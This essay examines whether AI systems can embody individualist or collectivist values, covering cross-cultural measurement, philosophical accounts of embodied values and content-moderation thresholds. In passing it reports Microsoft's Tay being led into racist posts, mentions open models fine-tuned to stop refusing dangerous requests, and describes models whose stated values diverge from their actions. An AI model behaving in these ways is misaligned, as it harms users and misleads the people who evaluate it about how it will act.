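# Whether AI systems can embody cultural values: individualist and collectivist aims in content moderation, privacy and autonomy

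## What do "individualist" and "collectivist" mean, and how well can they be measured?

Individualism and collectivism are terms from cross-cultural psychology, which compares how people think and behave in different societies. An individualist culture gives priority to personal choice, independence and individual rights. A collectivist culture gives priority to duties, roles and the interests of one's group, which may be an extended family, a religious community, a village or an employer. Psychologists have scored countries on a scale from individualist to collectivist since about 1980. In the 2020s researchers began to apply the terms to AI, because AI systems now give advice, filter speech and handle personal data in societies that weigh the individual and the group differently.

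Jackson Lu of MIT and two colleagues illustrated the problem with a small experiment in which they asked OpenAI's model GPT to advise an insurance company on two slogans. One began "Your future, your peace of mind", the other "Your family's future, your promise". GPT favoured the first when the researchers wrote in English and leaned towards the second when they wrote in Chinese, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. Either answer is defensible, because insurance protects both the buyer and the buyer's family, and the better slogan depends on what the audience cares about.

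The choice is harder when the user has to live with the answer. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas for AI systems, such as a conflict between a career and parents' wishes, and worded them so that neither option was obviously correct. Each ended with "What should I do?" An adviser who starts from the user's own ambitions and one who starts from what a child owes its parents can disagree even when both give careful, honest advice.

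### How a model comes to lean one way

GPT is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to requests. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in many passages, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. This teaches it the patterns in what people have written, including typical advice about parents and careers. The developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to shape how it behaves. Much of this fine-tuning relies on raters, people whom companies pay to judge texts, images or model answers. Raters compare replies to the same request, and the developers train the model to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. Companies also write rules for their models. A model can grade replies against these rules during training, and in everyday use companies include the rules in a standing instruction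 that precedes the user's message.

Cultural preferences can enter at any of these stages. Zhang, one of Lu's co-authors, pointed out in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) that most English training text comes from individualist cultures such as the United States, although many people in Singapore and Malaysia use English too. Raters bring their own sense of what a respectful or helpful reply is. Jeripity Venkata describes the written principles behind Anthropic's Claude models as explicitly favouring individual autonomy. Users also have some influence. When Lu's team told the models in English to play a Chinese person, the replies moved towards those the models gave in Chinese.

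Lu's team collected 100 replies in each language for every measure, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less certain, because comparing replies in two languages cannot separate the effects of training text and fine-tuning. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) accepts the pattern in the data but disputes that it reflects deep-seated cultural traits in the models. The study also took its idea of "Chinese" and "American" orientations from cultural psychology, and that idea has its own problems.

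### Country scores and two kinds of self

In 1980 Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher on culture, used two surveys of IBM employees from 1967 and 1973 to rate countries on individualism from 1 to 100. He treated individualism as a property of societies. In his account, where it is high, ties between people are loose and everyone looks after themselves and their immediate family, whereas in societies with low individualism, strong groups, often extended families, protect their members from birth and expect loyalty in return.

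The survey questions fit this definition poorly. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) lists the six items, all about the ideal job. Employees who cared about personal time, freedom in how they worked and challenging tasks moved their country's score towards individualism. Those who cared about training, good physical conditions and full use of their skills moved it towards collectivism. Only the item on personal time mentions family, and that item counts as individualist. IBM's staff were also mostly educated and middle class, which describes an average person in France but roughly the top 5% in India. Hofstede's original survey covered 40 countries, and some of the scores he added later are based on experts' estimates.

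Harry Triandis, a social psychologist, gave a fuller account in the 1990s that applies to people as well as countries. He asked whether people define themselves apart from their group or as part of it, whether they put their own goals or the group's first when these conflict, whether personal attitudes or social norms guide their behaviour, and whether they stay in relationships that no longer benefit them. *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* condenses this line of work to whether a culture values rights over duties (individualist) or duties over rights (collectivist).

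In 1991 Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that the difference lies in how people understand themselves. Someone with an independent self sees a person as a set of inner traits, motives and goals, and acts on them. Someone with an interdependent self sees a person mainly through roles and relationships, and adjusts to what others expect. *Cultural Psychology* (Kitayama and Salvador, 2024) reviews three decades of experiments on this idea. In one, American and Japanese participants recalled successes and failures and rated how much each had changed their self-esteem. The Americans reported that success raised their self-esteem more than failure lowered it, while the Japanese participants reported the reverse.

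Psychologists disagree on whether the country scores and the two kinds of self measure the same thing. Kitayama and Salvador hold that the two pairs of terms can be used interchangeably. Komisarof and Akaliyski follow Hofstede in keeping them apart. Hofstede insisted that "cultures are not king-size individuals", since a culture arises from how people interact and its logic need not match anyone's personality. An AI developer might use a country score to help choose a default for a national market, but could infer much about an individual user from that score only if Hofstede's opponents are right.

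### The World Values Survey and its two axes

The World Values Survey offers better data than IBM did. Its researchers have interviewed nationally representative samples in waves since 1981, in more than 100 countries in total, about social, political, moral and cultural values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses the latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, as many AI researchers do when they need a standard for comparing a model's values.

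In 2000, Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who designed the survey, and Wayne Baker ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, on selected questions. They found two statistically independent groups, which became the axes of the map that Inglehart later drew with Christian Welzel. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on attitudes to religion, authority, abortion and the nation. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People near the survival end report a lower quality of life, distrust people in general, hesitate to sign petitions and disapprove of homosexuality.

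Hofstede's dimension is a single scale that correlates only with the map's second axis, so the map can show differences between countries that Hofstede's scores cannot. The United States is slightly further towards self-expression than Japan, while Japan is much more secular-rational. Rich Western countries also differ from one another. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places Australia and the Nordic countries near the self-expression pole and the United States closer to survival. The map is limited here because neither axis directly measures whether people think they should put their family's needs before their own. A country can move towards self-expression because its people have become safer and more trusting, even if their views on what they owe their parents have not changed.

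### Why the questionnaires failed

In the 1990s psychologists, most of them in North America and Europe, wrote questionnaires that measured collectivism by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel good when I cooperate with others". Almost everyone in the field expected East Asians to score higher than Westerners. But Thomas Talhelm and three colleagues report in *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026) that a review of 76 studies found no reliable difference in collectivism between East Asia and the West. Dolan (2026) writes in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* that the surveys detected the expected gap no better than a coin flip. A 2002 meta-analysis had ranked Americans as more collectivist than people in Japan, the Philippines and Tanzania.

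One possible cause is response style. People in some cultures agree with survey statements more readily, whatever the content, and will endorse both "I often do my own thing" and a statement meant as its opposite. Researchers can correct for this by estimating how much each respondent tends to agree and subtracting it. Another possible cause is that people compare themselves with their compatriots, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. A woman in Osaka who is asked whether she values her family highly compares herself with other people in Osaka. If everyone reported only the distance between their own level and the national average, every country's mean would be zero, however far apart the countries really were. Abstract wording also causes confusion, since "my own thing" may mean red shoes to a pupil in Shanghai and thirty years of living alone to a New Yorker.

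Talhelm accepts that there is evidence for these explanations but thinks they don't address the main fault. In an essay for the Association for Psychological Science, *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, he argued that the questionnaires had confused duty with warmth. They portrayed collectivists as friendly and cooperative, but life in tightly bound groups is often less friendly than that, since people who cannot easily leave a group have good reason to watch its other members. In one experiment, Talhelm and colleagues had participants read about a co-worker who eagerly offered to help with an important project, then write what might happen next. Worry about sabotage appeared in 38% of the Chinese responses and 16% of the American ones, although the Chinese participants were more inclined to think of co-workers as family.

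The new study by Talhelm and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) replaces the old concept with a narrower one, responsibilism, which means binding duties in close relationships rather than general warmth towards others. A typical item asks whether families should keep their ageing parents at home. *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism* (ResponseSource, 2026) reports that 12,247 people answered the new scale in 100 countries, which hold about 90% of the world's population. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia, and North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The scale overlapped little with eight of the most-cited older scales.

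Even specialists' intuitions about individual items can be badly wrong. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, cites two examples from the study. Cultural psychologists overwhelmingly guessed that Americans would agree more with "Winning is everything", but on a scale from 1 to 7 the Chinese average was 3.5 and the American 2.3. They also expected the Chinese to agree more with a statement that ranks relationships above one's own accomplishments, but Americans averaged 4.6 and the Chinese 3.7.

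A sceptic could object that Talhelm modelled the new scale on older items that had already separated East from West, so the new map was likely to show the same divide again. The samples are also small, averaging about 120 people per country. The best answer to the sceptic is that responsibilism scores correlate better than the older scales with behaviour outside the questionnaire: how many people live alone, whether donors give blood for relatives or for strangers, and whether people expect a friend to lie for them in court. This evidence supports the map, but the link with living alone is weaker support because living alone costs money, so a country's wealth may explain part of it.

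### Two recent maps that disagree about East Asia

A few months earlier, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about East Asia in *Individualism–collectivism*. They built an index for 102 countries and territories from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They define individualism by three facets: freedom rather than conformity, tolerance rather than exclusion, and equality rather than discrimination. Japan and the United States are only 2.2 points apart on this 100-point index, according to Harris (2025) in *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*. Akaliyski's team calculated that Hofstede's scores overstated individualism in the English-speaking countries of the West by 27 points and collectivism in East Asian societies by 22 points.

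| Measure | What the questions concern | Most collectivist | Japan and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's original scores | Goals at work | Guatemala, Ecuador, Panama | United States far more individualist |
| Survival and self-expression axis | Trust, petitions, tolerance, quality of life | No collectivism score; survival values strong in ex-communist countries, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa | United States slightly nearer self-expression |
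| Akaliyski and colleagues' index | Freedom, tolerance, equality | Bangladesh, Egypt, Myanmar | Almost equal |
| Responsibilism | Duties to close family and friends | Africa and South Asia | East Asia as a region above North America |

The last two rows conflict less than they seem to. A man in Tokyo may accept divorce, ignore religion and still feel bound to take in his widowed mother. He would correctly count as an individualist on the first three-facet index and as a collectivist on Talhelm's scale. Some measures go further and count responsibility as individualist. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* measures collectivism with a formula from earlier work on the qualities that people want children to have. It adds one point each for picking religious faith and obedience, and subtracts one for picking feeling of responsibility. A parent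 who picks only responsibility scores −1, the most individualist result possible. Both measures use the word "responsibility", but this item presumably refers to answering for one's own actions, whereas Talhelm's items concern what one owes to particular people.

Kitayama and Salvador defend the broad contrast between the West and the rest despite such anomalies. They argue that a behaviour's cultural setting determines whether it serves independence or interdependence. Suspicion of one's friends in West Africa, for example, looks individualist but may come from ties that nobody can leave. The argument is plausible in that case and fits Talhelm's findings, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any behaviour can then be read as serving either. The narrower measures are more useful to a designer of AI systems, because the instruction "Make the assistant more collectivist" could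 produce advice to obey, to be kind to strangers or to look after one's parents, and the evidence gives no reason to expect these to go together.

### From a country to a person

Even a perfect country score would be a weak guide to any one user's values. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) examined whether people value nature above other humans or the reverse. In surveys that included 640,178 people from nationally representative samples, national characteristics explained 5% to 7% of the variation in the answers. The share will differ for other questions. To illustrate a share of this size, we can assume that countries account for 6% of the variation, that answers follow a normal curve, and that one country lies a standard deviation above the average country and another a standard deviation below. A person picked at random from the higher-scoring country will then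 score higher than a person picked at random from the other about 64% of the time. A system that used nationality alone to guess which of the two scored higher would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Education is one reason for the spread. Hedrih (2026), in *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research*, describes a study of 95 countries in which higher education, rather than wealth, made individuals culturally more similar to Western nations. A graduate in Lagos and a farmer two hours away may differ more from each other than Nigeria's average differs from Portugal's. Culture also varies by region. Talhelm's earlier research found more signs of collectivism in southern China, where generations of paddy rice farming required villages to share irrigation and pool labour, than in the wheat-growing north.

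Contrasting East with West hides still more, because it leaves out most of the world's regions. Eight of the ten most collectivist countries in Hofstede's ranking were in South and Central America, according to Simply Psychology's *Collectivist Culture*, yet psychologists went on to run most of their experiments on East Asians and North Americans. Latin America differs from East Asia in more than its degree of collectivism. Kitayama and Salvador report that some Latin American societies combine strong collectivism with loose social norms, and that people there choose and change their friends more freely than in most collectivist cultures. They suggest that interdependence in South Asia takes an argumentative form. An assistant that learned collectivism from Japanese or Chinese examples might avoid open disagreement to be polite, and a user in Delhi might find it evasive.

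Government policy is no better as a guide to a population's values. Komisarof and Akaliyski show how inferring values from institutions can go wrong. Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede's, took the weak American welfare state as a sign of lower individualism, reasoning that people without public support must depend on their families. Many American conservatives defend the same arrangement as individualist, since it leaves people to rely on themselves and keep what they earn. The policy is consistent with both readings, so it isn't evidence for either. People under the same political system can also differ in collectivism, as they do between China's rice and wheat regions. Laws can also serve rulers' own interests. A law that makes platforms delete criticism of officials is good evidence of what the officials want, but learning what the population wants requires asking people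 who can answer without fear.

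## What does it take for a machine to embody a value?

A developer with good evidence of what a population values would still have to build a system that respects those values. Some philosophers deny that a machine can carry a value at all, because they think technology is neutral. A knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill someone, and on this view only the use is good or bad. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) observes that people often assert this view as obvious, but philosophers seldom argue for it explicitly. If the view is correct, "an individualist chatbot" at most loosely describes the people who made or use the chatbot.

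### The neutrality debate

Joseph Pitt (2014) gave the fullest defence of the neutral view in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. He defined a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. On this definition a bridge has no values, because it can't endorse anything. He also argued that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could observe them there, but the drawings for a bridge show only lengths and materials. Different people may also see different things in the same object. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and the start of a professional career to a player, and Pitt asked which of them supplies the stadium's value.

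Pitt was answering a tradition that goes back to Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner's best-known example is about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep twelve-foot buses off the parkways, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from the public park at Jones Beach. Other scholars have since disputed the story. Heyndels notes that the argument holds even if the history is wrong, because Pitt claimed that artefacts cannot embody values, and even a hypothetical counterexample would refute that claim.

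Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is a closer parallel to AI because nobody planned its effects. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner accepted that the developers did not want to concentrate the industry, but he still said the harvester embodied a social order that rewards some people and punishes others, because decades of agricultural research had favoured large producers.

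Pitt's critics have attacked both his definition and his demand for observation. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, objects that if a value is an endorsement, no object could contain one, so the definition settles the question before anyone looks at a case. Heyndels adds that a value such as fairness is the thing people endorse, not their act of endorsing it. He also thinks Pitt looked for values in the wrong description of an object. Height and weight describe a lump of concrete, but its function makes it a bridge, and historians and sociologists routinely find out what functions things have, including unintended ones.

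Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to effectively perform a function that serves that value, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. For example, high bars that divide a city bench into single seats effectively stop homeless people from sleeping on it. An observer can apply the test without knowing what the designer was thinking, but people may disagree about what counts as a reasonable justification, since the city may reply that the bars are armrests.

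Pitt's critics have an extra argument when the technology is AI. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, grant that a bridge makes no decisions, but point out that an artificial agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by choosing among actions, has to rank its options. They cite experiments in text-based games, where agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. Pitt could reply that ranking options isn't the same as endorsing the ranking. That would protect his definition, but he would be conceding that a developer can build a system whose choices reliably follow one value rather than another, which is enough for anyone who wants to build cultural values into AI.

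### Designed for a value, and effective because of it

In 2020, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel extended to AI an earlier account of how artefacts embody values. He argues that an artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and that design promotes the value when the artefact is used properly. Proper use means following the plan for use that the makers give to users.

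A sea dike meets both conditions because engineers design dikes to keep people safe from floods, and a sound dike does so. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because its makers designed it to cut bread. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being because it fails to promote it, even though its makers intended it to. The two conditions must also be connected. A farmer's wall built to hold cattle does not embody safety from flooding if it happens to stop a flood.

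The account is meant to pick out values that belong to the object itself. A man who promises to look after a friend's vase has a reason to protect it, but that reason comes from his promise and would be the same if the vase were ugly. Van de Poel therefore distinguishes the embodied value from the intended value, which the designers have in mind, and the realised value, which comes about in use. Suppose a company wants an assistant to respect users' duties to their parents. If the assistant just tells everyone to obey their parents, the company's intention has failed and the design needs to change. If it gives good advice about those duties but people mostly use it to write excuses for missing family dinners, the value is embodied but not realised, and changing how people use the assistant may be enough.

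Van de Poel's account is hard to apply to cultural values because it counts something as a value only if there are good reasons to favour it, and people can value things that are not valuable. Two people who disagree about whether obedience is good would then disagree about whether an assistant that promotes obedience embodies any value. *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024) defines a value as whatever a person or group regards as important, which is easier to use when comparing cultures. With this definition, an observer can check van de Poel's two conditions without first deciding which culture is right.

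Van de Poel applies the conditions to whole systems as well as single devices, and he divides an AI system into five kinds of building block. On a social media platform these might be:

- technical artefacts, such as the servers and the app;
- human agents, such as moderators and users;
- institutions, meaning the laws, company rules and customs that people follow;
- artificial agents, such as a model that decides which posts to remove;
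- technical norms, meaning coded rules that govern the artificial agents, such as one that sends every borderline post to a human.

Humans have values but do not embody them, because nobody designed humans. The other four kinds of component can embody values. The system as a whole embodies a value if it promotes that value because of the components that people designed for it. Not every component has to serve the value. A company could make its platform more protective of free expression by changing the rule on borderline posts without changing the model. Van de Poel thinks researchers focus too much on the agents and neglect such rules.

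Unlike dikes, artificial agents can change their own behaviour in response to what they encounter. Van de Poel says that an agent has "disembodied" a value when it adapts until it no longer promotes a value it once embodied. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned habits of speech from Twitter users, and a coordinated campaign by trolls had it posting racist and antisemitic messages in less than a day. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), van de Poel argues that designing for values at the start cannot prevent this kind of change, because nobody can foresee everything an adaptive system will encounter. He recommends monitoring such systems for as long as they are in use and storing earlier versions to return to if needed.

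### Values in what an artefact makes possible

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, rejects the design condition, first because intentions are hard to discover. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and no one can tell which from the finished object. If one manufacturer copied another's product exactly but for a different purpose, the two objects could embody different values, and inspecting them would not show the difference. Klenk also objects that the design condition fixes an artefact's value when it is made, even though people constantly find new uses for existing objects.

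Klenk explains embodied values through affordances rather than intentions. An affordance is something that an object enables a person to do in given conditions. For example, a chair affords sitting to an adult but may not afford lifting to a child. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives some group of people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An AK-47 embodies a negative value, whatever its inventor intended, because it makes killing easy and there is strong reason to oppose that. The affordance exists even if nobody uses it, just as a chair in an empty room still affords sitting.

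Van de Poel considered dropping the design condition but decided that doing so would let in too many values, since almost anything can be misused. Klenk concedes that one can kill with a spoon, but he answers with three questions of degree: how many people the artefact gives the ability to, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are in which they would succeed. The rifle scores high on all three, and the spoon scores close to zero. Klenk admits that "normal" has no precise definition, though much of his account depends on it.

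### The objection that values are not parts

Johnson and Verdicchio think both accounts start from a misleading picture, in which a value is a fixed thing that an engineer can insert into code. They describe an advertisement for science and engineering jobs that was written to be gender-neutral. A social network showed it to fewer women than men, although the network's code contained no instruction to do so. The network sold each viewing by auction, and the job advertisement was outbid because other advertisers paid more to reach young women. The bias came from the code together with the market and ideas about women as shoppers, so rewriting the code alone would have missed much of the cause.

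Johnson and Verdicchio's other main example is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Its makers would describe its value as defending Israeli lives, while other people see it as a tool of domination. When Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through, they ask whether the system has lost its value even though its code hasn't changed. They conclude that values stay in human beings, who attribute them to machines.

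The example shows that embodiment depends on a system's surroundings, which is compatible with van de Poel's definition because it refers to proper use in appropriate circumstances. A dike built for the sea level of 1950 may no longer protect anyone by 2050, even if nobody has altered it, and we would naturally say that it no longer embodies safety. It also does not follow that values exist only in the observer's mind. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves accept that people have reasons for attributing values to artefacts, and that these reasons include the artefacts' characteristics.

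Their point about change is harder to answer. They defend a view known as co-production, which holds that technology and values shape each other, so the value a designer aimed at may change once the product is in use. Ideas of duty could change in this way. A daughter who moved abroad and did not visit may once have failed in her duty to her parents. If she now calls them by video every evening, and an assistant reminds her of their medical appointments, her family may come to see this as looking after them, or may decide that only her presence will do. An assistant designed for "duty to parents" would then have helped to change what that duty requires. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their systems as values evolve. It also distinguishes the values of users, of other people whom a system affects, of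 the majority and of policymakers, and an update that better fits one group's values may fit another's less well.

### Three test cases

Suppose that a government orders a platform to remove calls for a region's secession, and engineers train a filter on examples of such posts. If the filter works, it meets both of van de Poel's conditions. It is harder to say which value it embodies, because the officials may invoke national unity in the order but want to stay in office, and the engineers may only want to meet the specification. Klenk asks whose intentions count, and the answer isn't obvious here. Miller's test confirms that the filter isn't neutral, because a filter that recognises calls for secession and little else has no other reasonable justification.

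On Klenk's account, the filter embodies more than its makers planned. It lets moderators silence separatists on a large scale, and if engineers can easily retrain it on other examples, it also brings moderators close to being able to silence strikers. Van de Poel would treat silencing strikers like murder with a bread knife, as a use the filter was not designed for, until someone redesigns it for that purpose. If separatists switch to code words that the filter misses, it comes to resemble the pacemaker, because it does not have the effect its makers intended.

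The second case is a chatbot that leans individualist although nobody intended it to. Lu's experiment with insurance slogans gave a small example of this lean in English. Even if the chatbot reliably promotes independence, it fails van de Poel's first condition and does not embody individualism unless its developers designed it to promote independence. He discusses a similar case, a recommender system that unintentionally traps people in narrow circles of opinion. In his view, such a system fails to embody good values rather than embodying bad ones, and its makers have a duty to redesign it once the effect is systematic.

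Oddly, this verdict implies that if two chatbots give identical advice, one because its company wrote a principle in favour of personal autonomy and the other because of its training text, only the first embodies individualism. This is Klenk's problem of identical copies. Although the distinction makes no difference to a student in Jakarta who asks either chatbot whether to take a job far from home, it matters to someone who wants to know what the companies are responsible for.

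Klenk's account can include the second chatbot if the affordance is described carefully. He defines an affordance by what a person can do if they aim to do it, so a chatbot that argues equally well for leaving or staying, when asked, affords both. The lean appears when the student hasn't decided and asks what to do. The chatbot then makes it easy to reach a decision on individualist grounds by supplying the reasons. Because affordances depend on conditions, the same model could embody individualism more for a person who writes in English than for one who writes in Chinese. The clearest usage keeps "embodied value" for van de Poel's stricter sense and calls an unplanned preference a "lean", which need not have a smaller effect.

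In the third case, a company releases an open model that anyone can download, and others fine-tune it. One group trains it to give religious advice, and another trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is a form of redesign, so whoever does it becomes a designer and the new version can embody a new value. Klenk's complaint that van de Poel fixes values at the start is therefore weak here. Van de Poel also allows that people who devise and share a new way of using the same artefact have redesigned it, so a widely copied set of instructions for the model might count as a redesign even without further training.

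The two accounts differ over the original release. On van de Poel's account, the company is responsible for the values it designed into the model, while later versions have their own designers. The answers to Klenk's three questions count against the company if removing the refusals takes few resources and many people know how, because the release then gives them that ability. Van de Poel's advice to keep earlier versions helps less with an open model than with a hosted one, because the company can restore its own copy but cannot recall the copies that other people have changed.

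### Representing, stating and caring

A sea dike embodies safety but contains no representation of it. An AI system represents a value if something inside it stands for that value and can play a part in its processing. A system can also represent a value it does not embody. For example, a language model may be able to explain, in several languages, what Confucian writers thought children owe their parents, and still advise every user to follow their own ambitions. Van de Poel notes that an agent that learns its values from its surroundings may represent and reason about them even though its designers embedded no values in it. Representation can help a system uphold a value in situations its makers did not foresee, but a simple rule that sends hard cases to a human can embody a value without representing it.

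Several studies have found that the values a model states when asked are poor predictors of its behaviour. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six language models how far they agreed with a value, then had them choose between actions that expressed or rejected it. In one example about health in Nigeria, a model disagreed with the value of social power but chose the action that favoured it. The size of the gap between stated values and chosen actions varied with the value, the culture and the topic. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard 40-item values questionnaire with choices in everyday scenarios and found only modest agreement, in humans as well as in models.

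Language models can fail to act on their stated values even when they reason first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found this mismatch in a test of 4,941 scenarios, in which models stated their values, reasoned about a situation and then wrote what they would say in it. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more dependably than intervening in the reasoning. A model that scores as collectivist on a questionnaire may therefore still give individualist advice, so a developer who wants to know which value the model promotes has to examine its advice.

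People who say a machine cannot really have values often mean that it cannot care about anything. Whether that is true is an open question. Van de Poel doubts that artificial agents will have consciousness or intentions in the foreseeable future. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even an AI system without feelings could in principle have a conception of the good, which the philosopher John Rawls treated as one of the two moral powers that make someone a person. If so, a system might hold ends of its own without being able to suffer or enjoy anything.

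Whether a machine embodies a value does not depend on what goes on inside it. Van de Poel's conditions concern what its makers designed it for and what it does in use, and Klenk's concern what it enables people to do, so even a dike can embody a value. An assistant could reliably help a man keep his promises to his widowed mother without caring about him or her. Caring would not be enough either, since an assistant that cared about the family but gave it bad advice would, like a faulty pacemaker, fail to do what it was designed for.

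## How does a difference in values become a different objective?

A developer who wants a system to promote a value has to turn that value into an objective. An objective is what developers build or train a system to achieve, including how heavily they penalize each kind of error. Societies may disagree about how bad a mistake is, which benefits count, or what nobody may do, whatever the benefit. Each kind of disagreement takes a different mathematical form. Content moderation, which means deciding which material a platform removes, limits or labels, provides simple examples.

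### The cost of a mistake

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, estimates the probability p that a post is harmful. Removing a harmless post has a cost s, and leaving a harmful post up has a cost h. If correct decisions cost nothing, removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × s, because it is a mistake only when the post is harmless. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × h. Removal is the better choice when p × h is larger than (1 − p) × s, which rearranges to:

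p > s / (s + h)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. A society that considers wrongful removal four times as bad as leaving harm in place should set the threshold at 0.8, and a society with the opposite weighting should set it at 0.2. A post with a 0.5 probability of being harmful then stays up in the first society and comes down in the second, although both use the same classifier. Among 100 such posts, about 50 are harmless. In the first society, removing them all gives a weighted error of 50 × 4 = 200 and leaving them all up gives 50, while in the second these totals are reversed.

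The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Elkan also points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so in effect use a threshold of 0.5. This default is not neutral, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

A low threshold is not necessarily collectivist. A society may set h high, which lowers the threshold, to protect social peace or to protect one teenager whose classmates are bullying her. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), by a team at Facebook, discusses spam, where wrongful filtering mainly hurts the sender and missed spam hurts the reader. If the platform treats wrongful filtering as ten times worse than missed spam, the threshold is about 0.91. The platform is weighing one set of individuals against another, and no group interest is involved.

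Bakalar and colleagues also work backwards from a system's existing threshold to infer the relative weight of false positives and false negatives that would justify it. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, for example, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered its thresholds for automatically removing violent and graphic material from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, explained in its December 2023 decision *Al-Shifa Hospital* that Meta wanted to prioritise safety and that the change made wrongful removals more likely.

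The Board gives no figures, and other accounts differ. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that the threshold fell from 80% to 40%, while the digital rights group 7amleh puts the new threshold at 25% and says it applied particularly to Arabic and Palestinian content. At 80%, Meta would have treated a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation. At 40%, a missed violation would be one and a half times as bad as a wrongful removal, and at 25%, three times as bad. These ratios hold only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of posts with a score of 80% break the rules. Meta was responding to an emergency with limited capacity for human review, so the lower threshold is not evidence of a cultural preference.

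Bakalar and colleagues show that if each kind of mistake does the same harm whichever group it affects, the same threshold minimises the total harm from mistakes for both groups, even when one group breaks the rules more often. A platform that wants different thresholds for two countries therefore has to argue that mistakes matter differently in those countries.

### Counting cohesion

Societies can also disagree about what belongs in the total. Let B be the sum of the benefits to individuals and C a measure of social cohesion. Total welfare is then:

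W = B + λC

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of units of individual benefit that one unit of cohesion is worth. Suppose an open speech policy scores 100 for individual benefits and 40 for cohesion, and a restrictive policy scores 90 and 60. The restrictive policy trades 10 units of benefit for 20 units of cohesion, so it is better only if λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.25 the open policy has the higher weighted total, 110 to 105, but at λ = 1 the restrictive policy does, 150 to 140.

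The meaning of a given λ depends on the scales used to score cohesion and benefit. If researchers scored cohesion out of 10 instead of 100, the two policies would get 4 and 6, and the preferred policy would change at λ = 5. Two countries' weights are comparable only if both measure cohesion and benefit in the same way.

A harder problem is whether cohesion should be a separate term in the formula at all. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are irreducibly social. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, contrasts these with fresh air and national defence, which nobody can enjoy alone but whose value is still just what they do for each person. Taylor thinks language and culture are different. A sentence has meaning only within a language that no single speaker created, and a woman who wonders whether she is a good mother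 has to use standards that she shares with others. Rothfork's teaching notes, *Notes, Questions & Answers*, quote Taylor's claim that seeing culture as valuable only instrumentally "rests on a confusion". People cannot say what is good about music, for example, without drawing on the musical culture that is supposedly just a means to it.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas replied that anything valuable must be valuable to someone, and that a group has no interests apart from those of its members. Keba thinks this does not answer Taylor, who agrees that goods are good for individuals and denies only that we can understand all of them by studying individuals separately. Keba objects instead that Taylor has no good reason to stop at culture, which itself depends on natural facts such as death. This objection weakens Taylor's argument for giving cultural communities political autonomy,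 but it does not show that cohesion is worth no more than the sum of its benefits to separate people.

If Kukathas is right, a complete list of individual benefits already includes everything that cohesion is worth, so adding λC counts some of it twice. Suppose people's pleasure in living among neighbours they trust makes up 10 of the open policy's 100 points and 15 of the restrictive policy's 90. A developer who sets λ = 1 will choose the restrictive policy, even though the open policy scores higher, 100 to 90, when every benefit is counted once.

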